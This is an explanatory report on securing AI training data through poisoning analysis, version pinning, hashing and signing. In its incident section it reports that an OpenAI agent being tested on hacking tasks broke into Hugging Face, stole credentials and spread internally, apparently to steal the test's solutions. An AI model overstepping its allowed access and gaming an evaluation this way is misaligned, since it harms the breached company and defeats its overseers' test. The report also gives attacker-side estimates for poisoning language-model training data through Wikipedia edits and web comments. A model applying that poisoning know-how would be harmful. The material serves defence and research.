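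Text datasets are easier to check because maintainers usually distribute stored files. In *File checksums*, jwkirchenbauer asked for hashes of Dolma, a text corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. A staff member at Hugging Face, which hosts the corpus, replied that the storage system already names each file by its SHA-256 hash. Users can therefore detect a damaged download without a separate list of hashes.

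### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random moment will rarely get into a training set. An edit made just before the site is copied is more likely to be included. Wikipedia asks bulk users to download its official snapshots, known as dumps, instead of crawling the live site, and the dumps used to follow a very regular schedule.

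English Wikipedia's dumps began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, published the start time. Several programs copied articles in parallel, each working through its share in order of article number, and the job took nearly a day. The programs kept much the same pace from one dump to the next, so a program that reached an article five hours into one dump would probably reach it about five hours into the next.

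Carlini and colleagues used public edit histories to estimate when the programs that create Wikipedia dumps had copied each article. The estimates for a past dump were uncertain by about 30 minutes on average, and projecting them onto the next dump usually added at most another 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore expect to edit an article within an hour of the copy. In 18 months of Wikipedia's history, the researchers found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

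This suggests that about a third of well-timed edits would survive long enough. The published estimate is much lower, 6.5%, because the calculation is deliberately strict. The researchers knew only a range of times in which each article could have been copied. They counted an edit only if the attacker made it before that range began, and weighted it by the chance that it would still be there when the range ended. Editing earlier reduces the risk of missing the copy but gives editors more time to notice the change. The 6.5% is an average over all articles, using the timing that best balanced these risks.

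The number is a cautious estimate of how often a single edit gets into the dump if ordinary reverting is the only obstacle. The NSA and its partners present it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, which is far less plausible. An attacker would have to edit all of the roughly seven million English articles within a day, while Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks suspicious addresses. The researchers also chose the best timing with hindsight, though they think an attacker with more past data could do about as well.

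However, the 6.5% estimate may be too low for a narrow target. An attacker targeting one obscure subject can choose articles that few people watch and repeat an edit after someone reverts it. The researchers made no edits for ethical reasons, so they could measure only edits that somebody eventually noticed. A plausible wrong number in a medical article may last much longer than ordinary vandalism.

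Of the 35 Wikipedias in other languages that the researchers tested, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller encyclopaedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so the timing is more predictable. Models that use them also rely on them more, because there is less other text in those languages. The developers of multilingual BERT, an early language model, trained it entirely on Wikipedia.

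### Shuffling or delaying the snapshot

One defence is to copy the articles in random order. Suppose a dump takes 24 hours and editors need 2.5 hours on average to remove a malicious edit. An attacker who no longer knows when the program will reach an article has to hope that it happens during those 2.5 hours. If Δ is the review time and T is the length of the dump, the protected share is

1 − Δ/T = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

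So about 10% of malicious edits would still get in with shuffling, compared with the roughly 32% that would survive for an hour under the predictable schedule. Shuffling therefore cuts the attacker's success to about a third. The earlier estimate of 6.5% without the defence is less comparable because it rests on different assumptions. The formula also treats every edit as if it lasted for the average time, but about one reverted edit in ten lasts longer than a day, and shuffling within a day gives no protection against those.

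A better defence would be for Wikimedia to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Accepting corrections from everyone would let attackers delete good text. According to the researchers' data, editors catch 50% of the edits they eventually revert within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the surviving vandalism from 50% to 10%. Both defences fail against an edit that nobody recognises as malicious.

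Developers can do this themselves without waiting for Wikimedia. Because Wikipedia's edit history is public, they can take a month-old dump, look up which of its edits moderators have since reverted, and remove those edits before training.

Wikimedia has since changed its dumps, apparently for other reasons. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, describes a January 2026 decision to offer a new kind of export beside the old dumps and to publish both only once a month. The engineers recommend the new files because they are more stable, and don't mention poisoning. A monthly schedule gives attackers fewer chances, but each successful edit stays in the newest dump for longer.

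The new files also come with SHA-256 hashes. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, an engineer proposed SHA-256 as a replacement for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. The hashes don't protect against frontrunning, because they are computed from a dump that already contains the malicious edit.

The change in how Wikimedia makes the files may matter more. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* describes a table of every page's current text, which the foundation's engineers update daily and use to produce exports. Exports made this way probably no longer copy articles slowly in sequence, which made the old copying times so predictable. But the change could also help attackers. If one daily update sets the cut-off for all articles, an attacker has only one time to learn, and Wikimedia can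 no longer shuffle the order in which articles are copied. Holding back the export for review would still work. The old system still produces the pages-articles file, which leaves out discussion pages and which many text-processing tools read.

Even a perfect dump would protect only the developers who use it. The Signpost (2025), a newsletter by and for Wikipedia's editors, notes that Wikipedia text may reach language models more often inside larger datasets such as Common Crawl's.

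### Why a general crawl is harder to protect

Neither defence works for a general crawl. A hash is useful when someone has already seen a good version of the data, but when Common Crawl fetches the clinic's page on wound care, there is usually no approved earlier version to compare it with. Hashing the stored copy can't reveal whether the page was poisoned before it was fetched.

Delaying the release wouldn't help much either, because nobody would review two billion pages in the meantime. A program also can't treat a large change as suspicious, since the clinic may legitimately rewrite its whole site overnight.

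An attacker doesn't even need to control a page, since many sites let strangers add text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in training data. They examined 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4%. On their own copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers that stood in for poison, then ran the pages through the tools that developers use. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

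0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would be more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3. But an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that share. A more realistic goal is 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to plant a backdoor in earlier experiments. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. At the 6.5% rate for well-timed Wikipedia edits, about 3,800 edits would be enough, though Wikipedia's editors would be much more likely to notice.

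The 0.13% is probably too high for a real campaign. The simulation assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, but real sites may require an account, hold comments for approval or delete spam. Still, a planted comment that gets through can stay on the page for years, so the attacker doesn't need to buy a domain or predict a crawl.

Some site owners now poison crawls on purpose. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online communities opposed to AI, describes Poison Fountain, a service that generates corrupted text and code. Participating sites pass crawlers' requests on to it, so a crawler can receive different content from what human visitors see. This resembles split-view poisoning, except that the clean and corrupted versions exist at the same time, and the crawler may never have received the clean one. A hash taken at the crawl would then match the corrupted content.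 The campaign seems small so far. Its developer wrote 53.6% of the posts with a known author in the forum devoted to it, and data poisoning made up only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions in the study.

Propaganda is a larger source of hostile text. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI tools to publish millions of items. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found some of this content in Common Crawl and judged that the network's operators almost certainly intend to influence language models. The operators don't need either of the attacks that Carlini and colleagues described, because they own the sites and can leave the text online until a crawler arrives.

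For general crawls, Carlini and colleagues suggest looking for agreement between sites, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites at once. NSA and its partners repeat this advice, and recommend that organisations without the resources to vet crawled data avoid it until there are better ways to establish trust. Agreement is a reasonable test for widely copied pictures but is less useful for text, because one operator can publish the same false claim on many websites, while an accurate page written by one clinic may have no copies elsewhere.

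## Version pinning: fixing which copy is used

A developer who trains on crawled pages needs a version pin to make sure that every later run uses the same stored copy, though a pin can't undo changes made to the pages before they were crawled. Many references that look like pins still allow someone to change the data they point to.

### From a name to a hash

Suppose the hospital shares its guidelines on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models. Hugging Face manages most datasets with Git, a program that tracks changes to files. Each time someone saves a set of changes, Git creates a commit, which records all the files as they stood at that moment. Staff can refer to the data in five ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

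| Reference | Example | Who can change what it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Name | hospital/guidelines | The owner, or whoever later acquires the name |
| Branch | main | Anyone with permission to add commits |
| Tag | v5.1 | Anyone with permission to move the tag |
| Commit identifier | 40 hexadecimal digits | Only someone who can produce a SHA-1 collision |
| Content hash | SHA-256 of a file or manifest | Only someone who can produce a SHA-256 collision |

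A branch moves to each new commit automatically. People expect a tag to stay on one commit, so they use tags to mark releases, but the owner can delete a tag and recreate it on another commit. In March 2025, attackers moved the version tags of tj-actions/changed-files to a malicious commit. More than 23,000 software projects used this tool, and those that requested an old release by tag received the attackers' code. Projects that had pinned the full identifier of an earlier commit kept the original code.

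Git identifies each commit by a SHA-1 hash of its contents. SHA-1 is the weak point, because researchers produced the first collision for it in 2017, though current versions of Git detect the known attack. Large data files have some extra protection, because the commit stores only a small pointer containing each file's SHA-256 hash.

A SHA-256 hash of the whole manifest doesn't depend on Git or the website. The hospital can use it to check a copy from a colleague's hard drive. But a hash alone doesn't help anyone find the data, so a careful user records the commit identifier too.

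### One command, two datasets

On Monday, a researcher at another hospital loads the guidelines with one line of Python:

```
load_dataset("hospital/guidelines")
```

Hugging Face's *Loading methods* explains that a command with no stated version uses the branch called "main". On Monday that branch points to commit aaaaaa, in which the dose of some drug is 5 mg. On Tuesday a member of staff tidies up the table, accidentally changes the dose to 50 mg and saves the result as commit bbbbbb. On Wednesday the researcher runs the same line again and gets 50 mg, with no warning. The researcher could have prevented this by naming the commit:

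```
load_dataset("hospital/guidelines", revision="aaaaaa")
```

This line returns 5 mg on any day. The short identifiers come from Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*; real ones have 40 digits. According to Hugging Face's *Load*, the revision can also be a tag or a branch. A line with `revision="main"` looks pinned at a glance, but it behaves exactly like the unpinned line.

A branch can move during a download. According to a reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, Hugging Face's model library looks up the exact commit at the start, but if it later has to download another single file, it may request the original branch again. If the branch is updated between the two requests, the user could get files from different commits. Another function, snapshot_download, looks up the commit once and takes every file from it. Developers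 who want the newest data can do the same by hand by looking up the commit that "main" points to and using it for the whole run. Recording that commit in the log, rather than only "main", lets others repeat the run with the same data after the branch has moved.

### When an account name changes hands

A bare name, the weakest kind of reference, can come under a stranger's control. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows how this happens on Hugging Face. When an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register its name and upload files under the old addresses.

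Users may get some warning, because the old address stops working until somebody claims it. They get none if the organisation first transferred its files to a new account, since Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. If an attacker then registers the old name, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's files instead of the real ones.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this with models. They registered abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still listed in their catalogues, and uploaded models containing code that opened a connection back to the researchers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines running them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose owners have disappeared.

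Saraf and Balassiano didn't test datasets, but datasets have the same kind of address, so the attack would probably work on them too. The attack resembles buying an expired domain, except that registering an account is free. Pinning a commit stops it. The attacker's new repository won't contain the pinned commit, so the download fails. If the attacker copies the original history to make the download work, the user gets the original data. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning a commit and, for sensitive systems, keeping a copy in storage the organisation controls.

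### Tools that keep old versions

Hugging Face's revisions are one of several ways to keep earlier versions of a dataset. The others suit developers who store their own data, and they differ in whether a user can check the data against the pin:

| Tool | What the user pins | Does the pin verify the data? | How an old version can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face datasets | A commit | Yes | The owner deletes files or history |
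| DVC | A Git commit containing MD5 hashes | Yes, against accidents | Someone clears the separate data storage |
| lakeFS | A commit | It fixes the list of files, but their contents sit in separate storage | Clean-up rules, or deletion in that storage |
| Iceberg, Delta Lake | A version number or a time | No | Routine clean-up |

Data Version Control (DVC) writes a small text file containing the data's hash, and the developer commits that file to Git with the training code. One commit then pins both the code and the data. DVC uses MD5, so it will detect a damaged file but not a swap between two files that a contributor built to have the same hash. A team that accepts outside data should therefore add a SHA-256 manifest.

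lakeFS applies Git's idea of branches and commits to cloud storage, where a dataset may consist of millions of files. Creating a branch copies no data, so a developer can try out a new filter on a branch without touching the version that others use. However, an administrator with direct access to the storage can bypass lakeFS and overwrite a file there.

Apache Iceberg and Delta Lake are table formats, which organise many data files into one large database table. Each change creates a new list of the table's files, and the older lists remain available for a while. Users can query the table as of an earlier version or date, a feature known as time travel. This is convenient for undoing mistakes but makes a poor long-term pin. The version number isn't a hash, so it can't be used to detect a replaced file. Delta Lake's clean-up command also deletes files removed from the table more than seven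 days earlier by default.

Some storage services don't keep earlier versions of files, so users have no version to pin. Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets* describes a newer service of this kind for large collections of files, which users can overwrite. People who take data from such a bucket have to record their own hashes.

Even a commit pin works only as long as somebody keeps the data. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* warns that owners can permanently delete large files, after which downloads of older commits that need them will fail. Owners can also squash a dataset's history into a single commit, which permanently removes the old versions. Hugging Face suggests squashing when a history gets very long, because the site starts to slow down after a few thousand commits. Frequently updated datasets are therefore the most likely to lose their old versions, even though their users need pins most.

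A failed download is much safer than one that returns the wrong data, but it still prevents anyone from repeating the run. The library keeps earlier versions on the user's disk until the user deletes them. Users who want a more durable copy can buy extra private storage from Hugging Face at a base price of $18 per terabyte per month. Storing 25 terabytes, the size of Olmo 3's training text, would cost about $450 a month, which is a small expense for a company that trains large models, though perhaps not for a university group.

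### What Croissant records

Croissant is a standard, machine-readable format for describing datasets, maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. Any of the tools above could supply the data that a Croissant file describes. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) defines the current version, 1.1, which has fields for each data file's name, address, size, file type, MD5 hash and SHA-256 hash.

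The dataset as a whole also gets a version number. Dublin Core, another metadata standards body, notes in its summary of Croissant 1.0 that these numbers have three parts, as in 2.1.0. It adds that the specification gives guidance on "live" datasets, whose data change continually. Such datasets are awkward to hash because each update makes the existing hash out of date.

A published hash can also be wrong from the start. An example in MLCommons' documentation for version 1.0 describes PASS, a collection of pictures without people. The value in its SHA-256 field has 32 hexadecimal digits, the length of an MD5 hash, instead of 64. A program that compared this value with the file's real SHA-256 hash would reject an intact file. The error is trivial, but it suggests that nobody had run the check.

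If the hospital hashes its Croissant file and records the hash elsewhere, the file can serve as a manifest, and that single hash pins both the description and the data.

### What else a repeatable run depends on

Two developers can pin the same commit and still train on different data, because several programs handle the records between the download and the model. To repeat a run, a developer also has to fix:

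- the code and settings of every filter, including blocklists and any model that scores the text;
- the rules for removing duplicates, and for choosing which copy to keep;
- the tokeniser and its version;
- the mixture weights, which set how much text comes from each source and how often it repeats;
- the random seed, the order of the records and how the program divides them among machines;
- the code that loads the data, including the versions of the libraries it uses.

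Requesting the same percentage slice of the same dataset can return different records depending on the rounding rule, and the difference is easy to miss. Hugging Face's loading guide gives the example of taking the records between 50% and 52% of a set of 999. The library's default rounding rule returns 19 records, starting at number 500. An alternative rule, which makes every 1% slice the same size, returns 18 records starting at number 450, so the two selections have no records in common. A later release of the library also changed its default way of shuffling streamed data, so the same seed may now give a different order.

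Library updates can stop a dataset from loading. Some datasets used to come with a loading script, a Python program that prepared the data on the user's machine. Version 4.0.0 of the Datasets library dropped support for these scripts. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported that GAIA, a test for AI assistants, no longer loaded. The maintainer replied that there hadn't been time to convert it. Users of CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text with the names labelled, had the same problem. A reply in *Cannot load Conll2003* suggested going back to version 3.6.0 or loading a copy from a different account. Because that copy comes from a different publisher, anyone who switches to it should first compare its records with the original's.

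### A dataset can carry code

Dropping loading scripts made sense because anyone who loaded a dataset with one ran a stranger's program. Hugging Face had already disabled the online preview on its site for datasets with scripts because some people were abusing it, according to a reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*.

In July 2026 an attacker used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded datasets to run code on a server. The attacker, an autonomous AI system, then stole credentials and spread to other internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. It found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets,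 but no evidence that the attacker had altered any public dataset or model.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the summary of a detailed timeline that Hugging Face later published. The attacker was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks, and it apparently broke in to steal the solutions. The only customer content it reached was five datasets that seemed to be related to the test.

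If the agent had altered public datasets, a user who had pinned a commit beforehand would have received either the old data or an error, while a user of "main" would have received the altered version. Pins and hashes from before the attack also let users confirm the company's finding for their own datasets without relying on the breached company's own investigation.

Pinning does not protect against a dataset that was malicious from the start, because the pinned copy contains the harmful code. Plain formats such as CSV and Parquet are safer than scripts, but the program that reads them can have flaws. According to the timeline, one of the two routes involved a data file. A developer who has to open an unfamiliar dataset should do so on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or access keys.

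### When the pinned version is illegal to keep

Pinning preserves a version even when nobody should have it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the image list LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reports more than 3,000 suspected images. Stanford confirmed that 1,008 links led to abuse images or likely abuse images. LAION, the non-profit organisation that made the dataset, withdrew it on 19 December and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

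LAION (2024) describes how it produced a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, about eight months later. Because looking at the images would have been illegal and harmful, LAION compared hashes. It obtained about 16 million from two child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, and more from Stanford. It checked these against hashes it had computed for LAION-5B in early 2023 as a precaution against the poisoning attacks that Carlini and colleagues described. LAION found 2,236 matching links, including Stanford's 1,008, and removed them all without opening any.

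LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on links to known material, since many of the links were probably dead. That seems too confident, because exact hashes would miss a known image that a website had re-saved. LAION also removed about 65 million other links that its automatic filters had flagged, and these may have included some of the re-saved images.

A public list of the 2,236 links would have guided people to illegal images. LAION removed many other links at the same time, so people with an old copy can compare it with the new one and delete everything that is missing without learning which links were illegal.

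LAION can't force anyone to do this. Withdrawing the dataset stopped new downloads from LAION, but people could still use the copies they already had, and the models trained on it remained. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the Stanford report recommended retiring image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible, and that the company Runway had recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face.

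People can have less drastic reasons to want data removed. European data-protection law gives individuals a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data. While LAION was working on the new version, Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them, but removed every link that matched. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable for people who keep to their terms, so an author who takes a text off a website usually can't stop others from using the copies they have. A commercial contract, however, may require the developer to delete the data when the contract ends. According to MLCommons (2026), Croissant 1.1 can encode permissions and restrictions on use, which would help a developer find the affected datasets if somebody updates the description.

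### Correcting a version without losing track of it

Researchers repeating a 2023 experiment need the exact data it used, but the people in that data, and sometimes the law, may require that nobody use that version again. No pinning method can meet both demands, though publishers can limit what each side loses.

The usual remedy is a successor version, as with Re-LAION-5B. It should have its own identifier and a description that names the version it replaces and explains what changed. Redirecting the old address to the successor is riskier. By June 2026, an old LAION-5B address on Hugging Face led to LAION's cleaned dataset. The redirect kept visitors away from the withdrawn links, but the page listed 33 models as having trained on the cleaned version. One of them, idefics-80b-instruct, was last updated in October 2023, ten months before that version came out. Anyone checking which models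 had trained on the original LAION-5B could be misled.

A tombstone is a short notice that stays at a dataset version's old address after the data are removed. It gives the version's hash, when and why it was removed, and a link to its successor. A program that requests the old version gets an error with an explanation, and a reader of an old paper can still tell which dataset it used.

Neither remedy helps people who already have a copy. The publisher can maintain a revocation list of the hashes of records that nobody should use any more, and the loading program can check it before each run. The hospital could use this to withdraw one dangerous dosage table from every department without issuing a new collection. The list has to be current, so a computer that is never online won't benefit. It also needs protection, because an attacker who can add to it can block good guidelines.

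A Merkle tree allows a more precise deletion. Suppose the hospital has to erase d6 from the tree over eight guidelines. It can delete the document and keep only its hash, h6. The remaining seven documents and h6 still produce the root R, so anyone can confirm that the seven are unchanged and see where one is missing. Deleting a large file on Hugging Face has a similar effect, since the old commit still contains the file's hash. But a single file may hold millions of people's records, and the owner can't remove just one person's records this way.

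If a publisher erases a record but keeps its hash, someone may be able to recover the record. If the record was only a ten-digit telephone number, they could hash all ten billion possibilities on an ordinary graphics card in minutes and find the match. The publisher can prevent this by adding a long random value to each record before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the record. The publisher has to add these values when it first builds the tree.

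## Signatures: who vouches for a dataset

Suppose a university wants to train a model on the hospital's 1,000 guidelines and pins the collection by its hash. It still has to get the right hash from somewhere safer than the download page. If the hospital signs each release, the university only has to obtain the hospital's public key safely once. It can then check every later release with that key, whether the files come from a website or a colleague's hard drive.

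### Signing and checking, step by step

Cryptographers call a signature scheme secure if an attacker can't feasibly forge a signature on a new message, even after getting signatures on any other messages they choose.

To sign its guidelines, the hospital would:

1. list every file and its hash in a manifest;
2. hash the manifest, or build a Merkle tree, to get a single root hash;
3. write a short statement containing the dataset's name, its version and the root hash;
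4. sign the statement with its private key;
5. publish the files and the manifest along with the statement, the signature and a certificate, in which a third party confirms that the public key belongs to the hospital.

The university's software would then:

1. hash every file and reject the dataset if any file is missing, altered or not in the manifest;
2. recompute the root hash and compare it with the one in the statement;
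3. check the signature on the statement, using the public key in the certificate;
4. check that a trusted authority issued the certificate, that it names the hospital, and that it was valid at the time of signing;
5. check that the statement gives the expected dataset name and version.

Programmers can easily leave out parts of the last two steps, because genuine datasets still pass. Software that doesn't check the name on the certificate will accept a correct signature from anyone who has a certificate. Software that doesn't check the version is open to a rollback attack, in which someone who controls the download site serves the hospital's genuine 2012 edition instead of the current one. The attack works because publishing a new edition doesn't invalidate the old one's signature.

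### Whose key is it?

The simplest arrangement is a long-lived key. The hospital keeps one private key for years and gives the matching public key directly to the people who need it. No third party is involved, but the hospital has to guard the private key the whole time and warn every user if someone steals it. In May 2023, PyPI, the main download site for Python software, stopped accepting signatures made with PGP, a program that uses long-lived keys (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*).

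A larger organisation can run its own certificate authority or pay an outside one. Users install the authority's root certificate, and the authority certifies a separate key for each department. If a department loses its key, the authority revokes the certificate for that key. But revocation only protects users who hear about it, and it doesn't scale well, according to the documentation of Sigstore, an open-source signing project.

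The authority can also make mistakes. In October 2026 a researcher found that anyone could work out the private keys behind eight certificates from eMudhra, an Indian authority. According to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026), each key should have been a random number more than 100 digits long, but all eight were smaller than 256, and one was 4. Two of the certificates were for signing code. The keys had been guessable for about seventeen months, though eMudhra said it had never used them to issue certificates to customers. The major browser makers blocked the certificates within days, but some devices have no reliable way of learning about a revocation. Staff at a hospital that runs its own authority could make a similar mistake.

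Sigstore is designed to avoid both long-lived keys and revocation, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for machine-learning files. The signer's program generates a new key pair. The signer logs in with an existing account, and the login provider issues an identity token, a short signed message confirming who has logged in. (An automated job can have an identity too.) Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate linking the public key to that identity. The certificate lasts about ten minutes. The program signs the files and discards the private key, and a public log called Rekor records the signature and the certificate. Years later, a user can still confirm that the signer made the signature during those ten minutes.

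This means there is no old key for a thief to steal, but users now depend on the login provider and on Fulcio. PyPI compares this dependence to the way browsers rely on certificate authorities to identify websites.

| | Long-lived key | Organisation's certificate authority | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user must obtain safely | The publisher's public key | The authority's root certificate and the publisher's name | Sigstore's root certificates and the publisher's login identity |
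| What a thief needs | The private key | A department's key, or the authority's | Access to the login account |
| When the theft stops being useful | When every user has stopped trusting the key | When every user has learned of the revocation | Normally, soon after the owner regains the account |
| Public record of signatures | No | Usually not | Yes |

The word "normally" in the last column matters, because until November 2026 a flaw in Sigstore let a thief go on signing forever. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, a report by the security company that found it, traces the flaw to Ed25519, one of the signature schemes that Sigstore accepts. An Ed25519 signature consists of two values, R and S, and a program accepts it if

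S·B = R + h·A

where B is a fixed point on a curve, A is the signer's public key, and h is a hash that depends on the message. Sigstore accepted a public key equal to the curve's zero point. With that key, h·A is zero whatever the message is, so a single fixed signature is valid for every file. An attacker with one stolen login token could get a certificate for this key, have the signature timestamped while the certificate was valid, and attach both to any file afterwards. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed it the same day. Users who haven't updated their checking software may still be exposed.

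### When a publisher signs two versions

A signature doesn't prevent a publisher from giving different data to different people. Someone at the hospital could send the university a version 5.1 in which a dose is 50 mg and send an outside auditor a version 5.1 in which it is 5 mg, both signed by the hospital. Each recipient's signature check would succeed, and neither would have any reason to ask what the other received.

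A transparency log can expose this. It is a public, append-only list, usually a Merkle tree. The hospital adds an entry whenever it signs a dataset, and the university refuses any dataset that comes without proof that its entry is in the log. The hospital would therefore have to record both versions publicly. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* likewise explains that nobody can produce a signature on one of the company's own tools and then hide it.

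The log's operator might also show one log to the university and another to the auditor. To prevent this, independent parties called witnesses keep the root hash they last saw. When the log grows, they countersign the new root only after checking a short proof that the new tree still contains all the old entries in the same order. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* announced a redesign of the project's log with built-in witnessing.

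Public logging exposes such a split view only if someone reads the log and notices both entries. Each version of the guidelines could have a valid entry, and both recipients' checks would still succeed. Google, which helped develop Sigstore's tools for models, therefore overstated the protection when it wrote in 2025 that public logging makes split views impossible and ensures that every user gets the same model.

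How easily outsiders can check a log depends on what its entries contain. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the log for the programming language Go, which holds the hash of each published package. If a package has changed since it was logged, its hash no longer matches the entry. Sigstore's log is less specific. According to Sigstore, an entry holds the file's hash, the signature and the certificate. An observer who finds two entries from the hospital may not be able to tell whether they are two copies of version 5.1 or two unrelated datasets. A publisher who wants to allow outside checks should log the dataset's name and version with its root hash, and users' software should reject any version with two different roots.

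Sigstore's *Threat Model* advises all signers, including dataset publishers, to watch the log for unauthorised use of their identity. If the hospital releases four datasets a year and finds a fifth entry, somebody else has signed in its name. But the entries are public and can include an employee's email address. An organisation can run a private copy of Sigstore instead, but then fewer outsiders can spot a problem.

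### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, has turned these methods into a standard format for AI models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes a separate signature file that contains a manifest and a single signature covering the whole manifest. Publishers don't have to repackage the model to sign it. They can use a bare key, a self-signed certificate, an organisation's certificate authority or Sigstore. To check a Sigstore signature, the user has to enter the signer identity they expect, so the software can't skip that check.

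Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used its own certificate to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download that certificate from the catalogue's own servers. An attacker who took over those servers could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, so a careful user would save the certificate once and reuse it. The published check also doesn't consult a transparency log, so it wouldn't help expose an altered model sent to only one customer.

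OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. In the prototype, Kaggle uses Sigstore to sign each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity, then shows visitors that the model is signed. Uploaders don't have to do anything extra, which probably matters more for adoption than any feature of the format. But if someone breaks into an uploader's account, the models they upload are also signed automatically with that uploader's identity.

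OpenSSF announced dataset signing as a goal when it released the first stable version of the software in April 2025. In *From Model to Trust*, published that July, Maruseac (2025) proposed a single manifest covering a model, its datasets and related files. In a July 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Maruseac said that version 1.1 had come out in October 2025, that 1.2 would follow soon, and that the group still wanted to extend signing to datasets in future.

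The software treats a model as a folder of files, so it can already sign a folder of guidelines. Maruseac said that almost nothing would have to change except the label describing the folder's contents. The delay comes from the developers wanting one file to hold every signed claim about a model, such as its test scores and the model it derives from, and they haven't agreed on a format. One proposal puts each claim on its own line, but then somebody could delete an unflattering line and leave the others valid.

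A publisher can sign a dataset with OMS, but until there is a standard label, the signature won't identify it as a dataset to other people's software. Manifest size could also be a problem. A manifest of a few thousand large files is easy to handle, but one that listed every image in LAION-5B separately would contain well over 100 gigabytes of hashes.

### C2PA: a signed record with ingredients

An OMS signature records one signer's approval of everything in a folder. The Content Credentials format can also keep the signatures of the people who made the individual files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, developed it for photographs and video. A credential is a signed record of where a file came from and how people have edited it.

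C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to apply this to datasets. A single-file dataset needs only one credential containing the file's hash. For a dataset with many files, the publisher signs a top-level credential that lists each file as an "ingredient", and each ingredient can have its own credential. Suppose the hospital assembles 10,000 photographs of wounds, taken at several clinics with cameras that sign their pictures. The top-level credential would show that the hospital chose these files, and each photograph's own credential would show which camera took it. Someone who broke into the hospital's storage and swapped a picture would have to forge both credentials.

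Text files and most dataset formats can't hold credentials inside the file, as photographs and videos can, so the guidance puts the credential in a separate "sidecar" file, which people can easily lose when they copy the data.

For large collections, the guidance recommends a plain list of addresses and hashes, which can contain other lists. In its example, a top-level record covers the training, testing and evaluation parts of a dataset. Recording the split is useful because an attacker can do damage just by moving files between the parts, and a developer can make a model look better by picking easy test cases. An outsider can use the lists to confirm that no test file is byte-for-byte identical to a training file. The guidance warns that attackers can also tamper with the order in which a model receives the data, but the example doesn't record that order. Publishers shouldn't copy another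 of its examples, which uses SHA-1 to hash a model file.

### What the agencies recommend

In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partner agencies ask organisations to sign the original version of their data and to have each later revision signed by the person who made it. The agencies also ask organisations to sign data on arrival and, where feasible, to keep it in a signed, append-only database. If someone permanently crops or resizes an image, the new version becomes a new entry with a note of the change.

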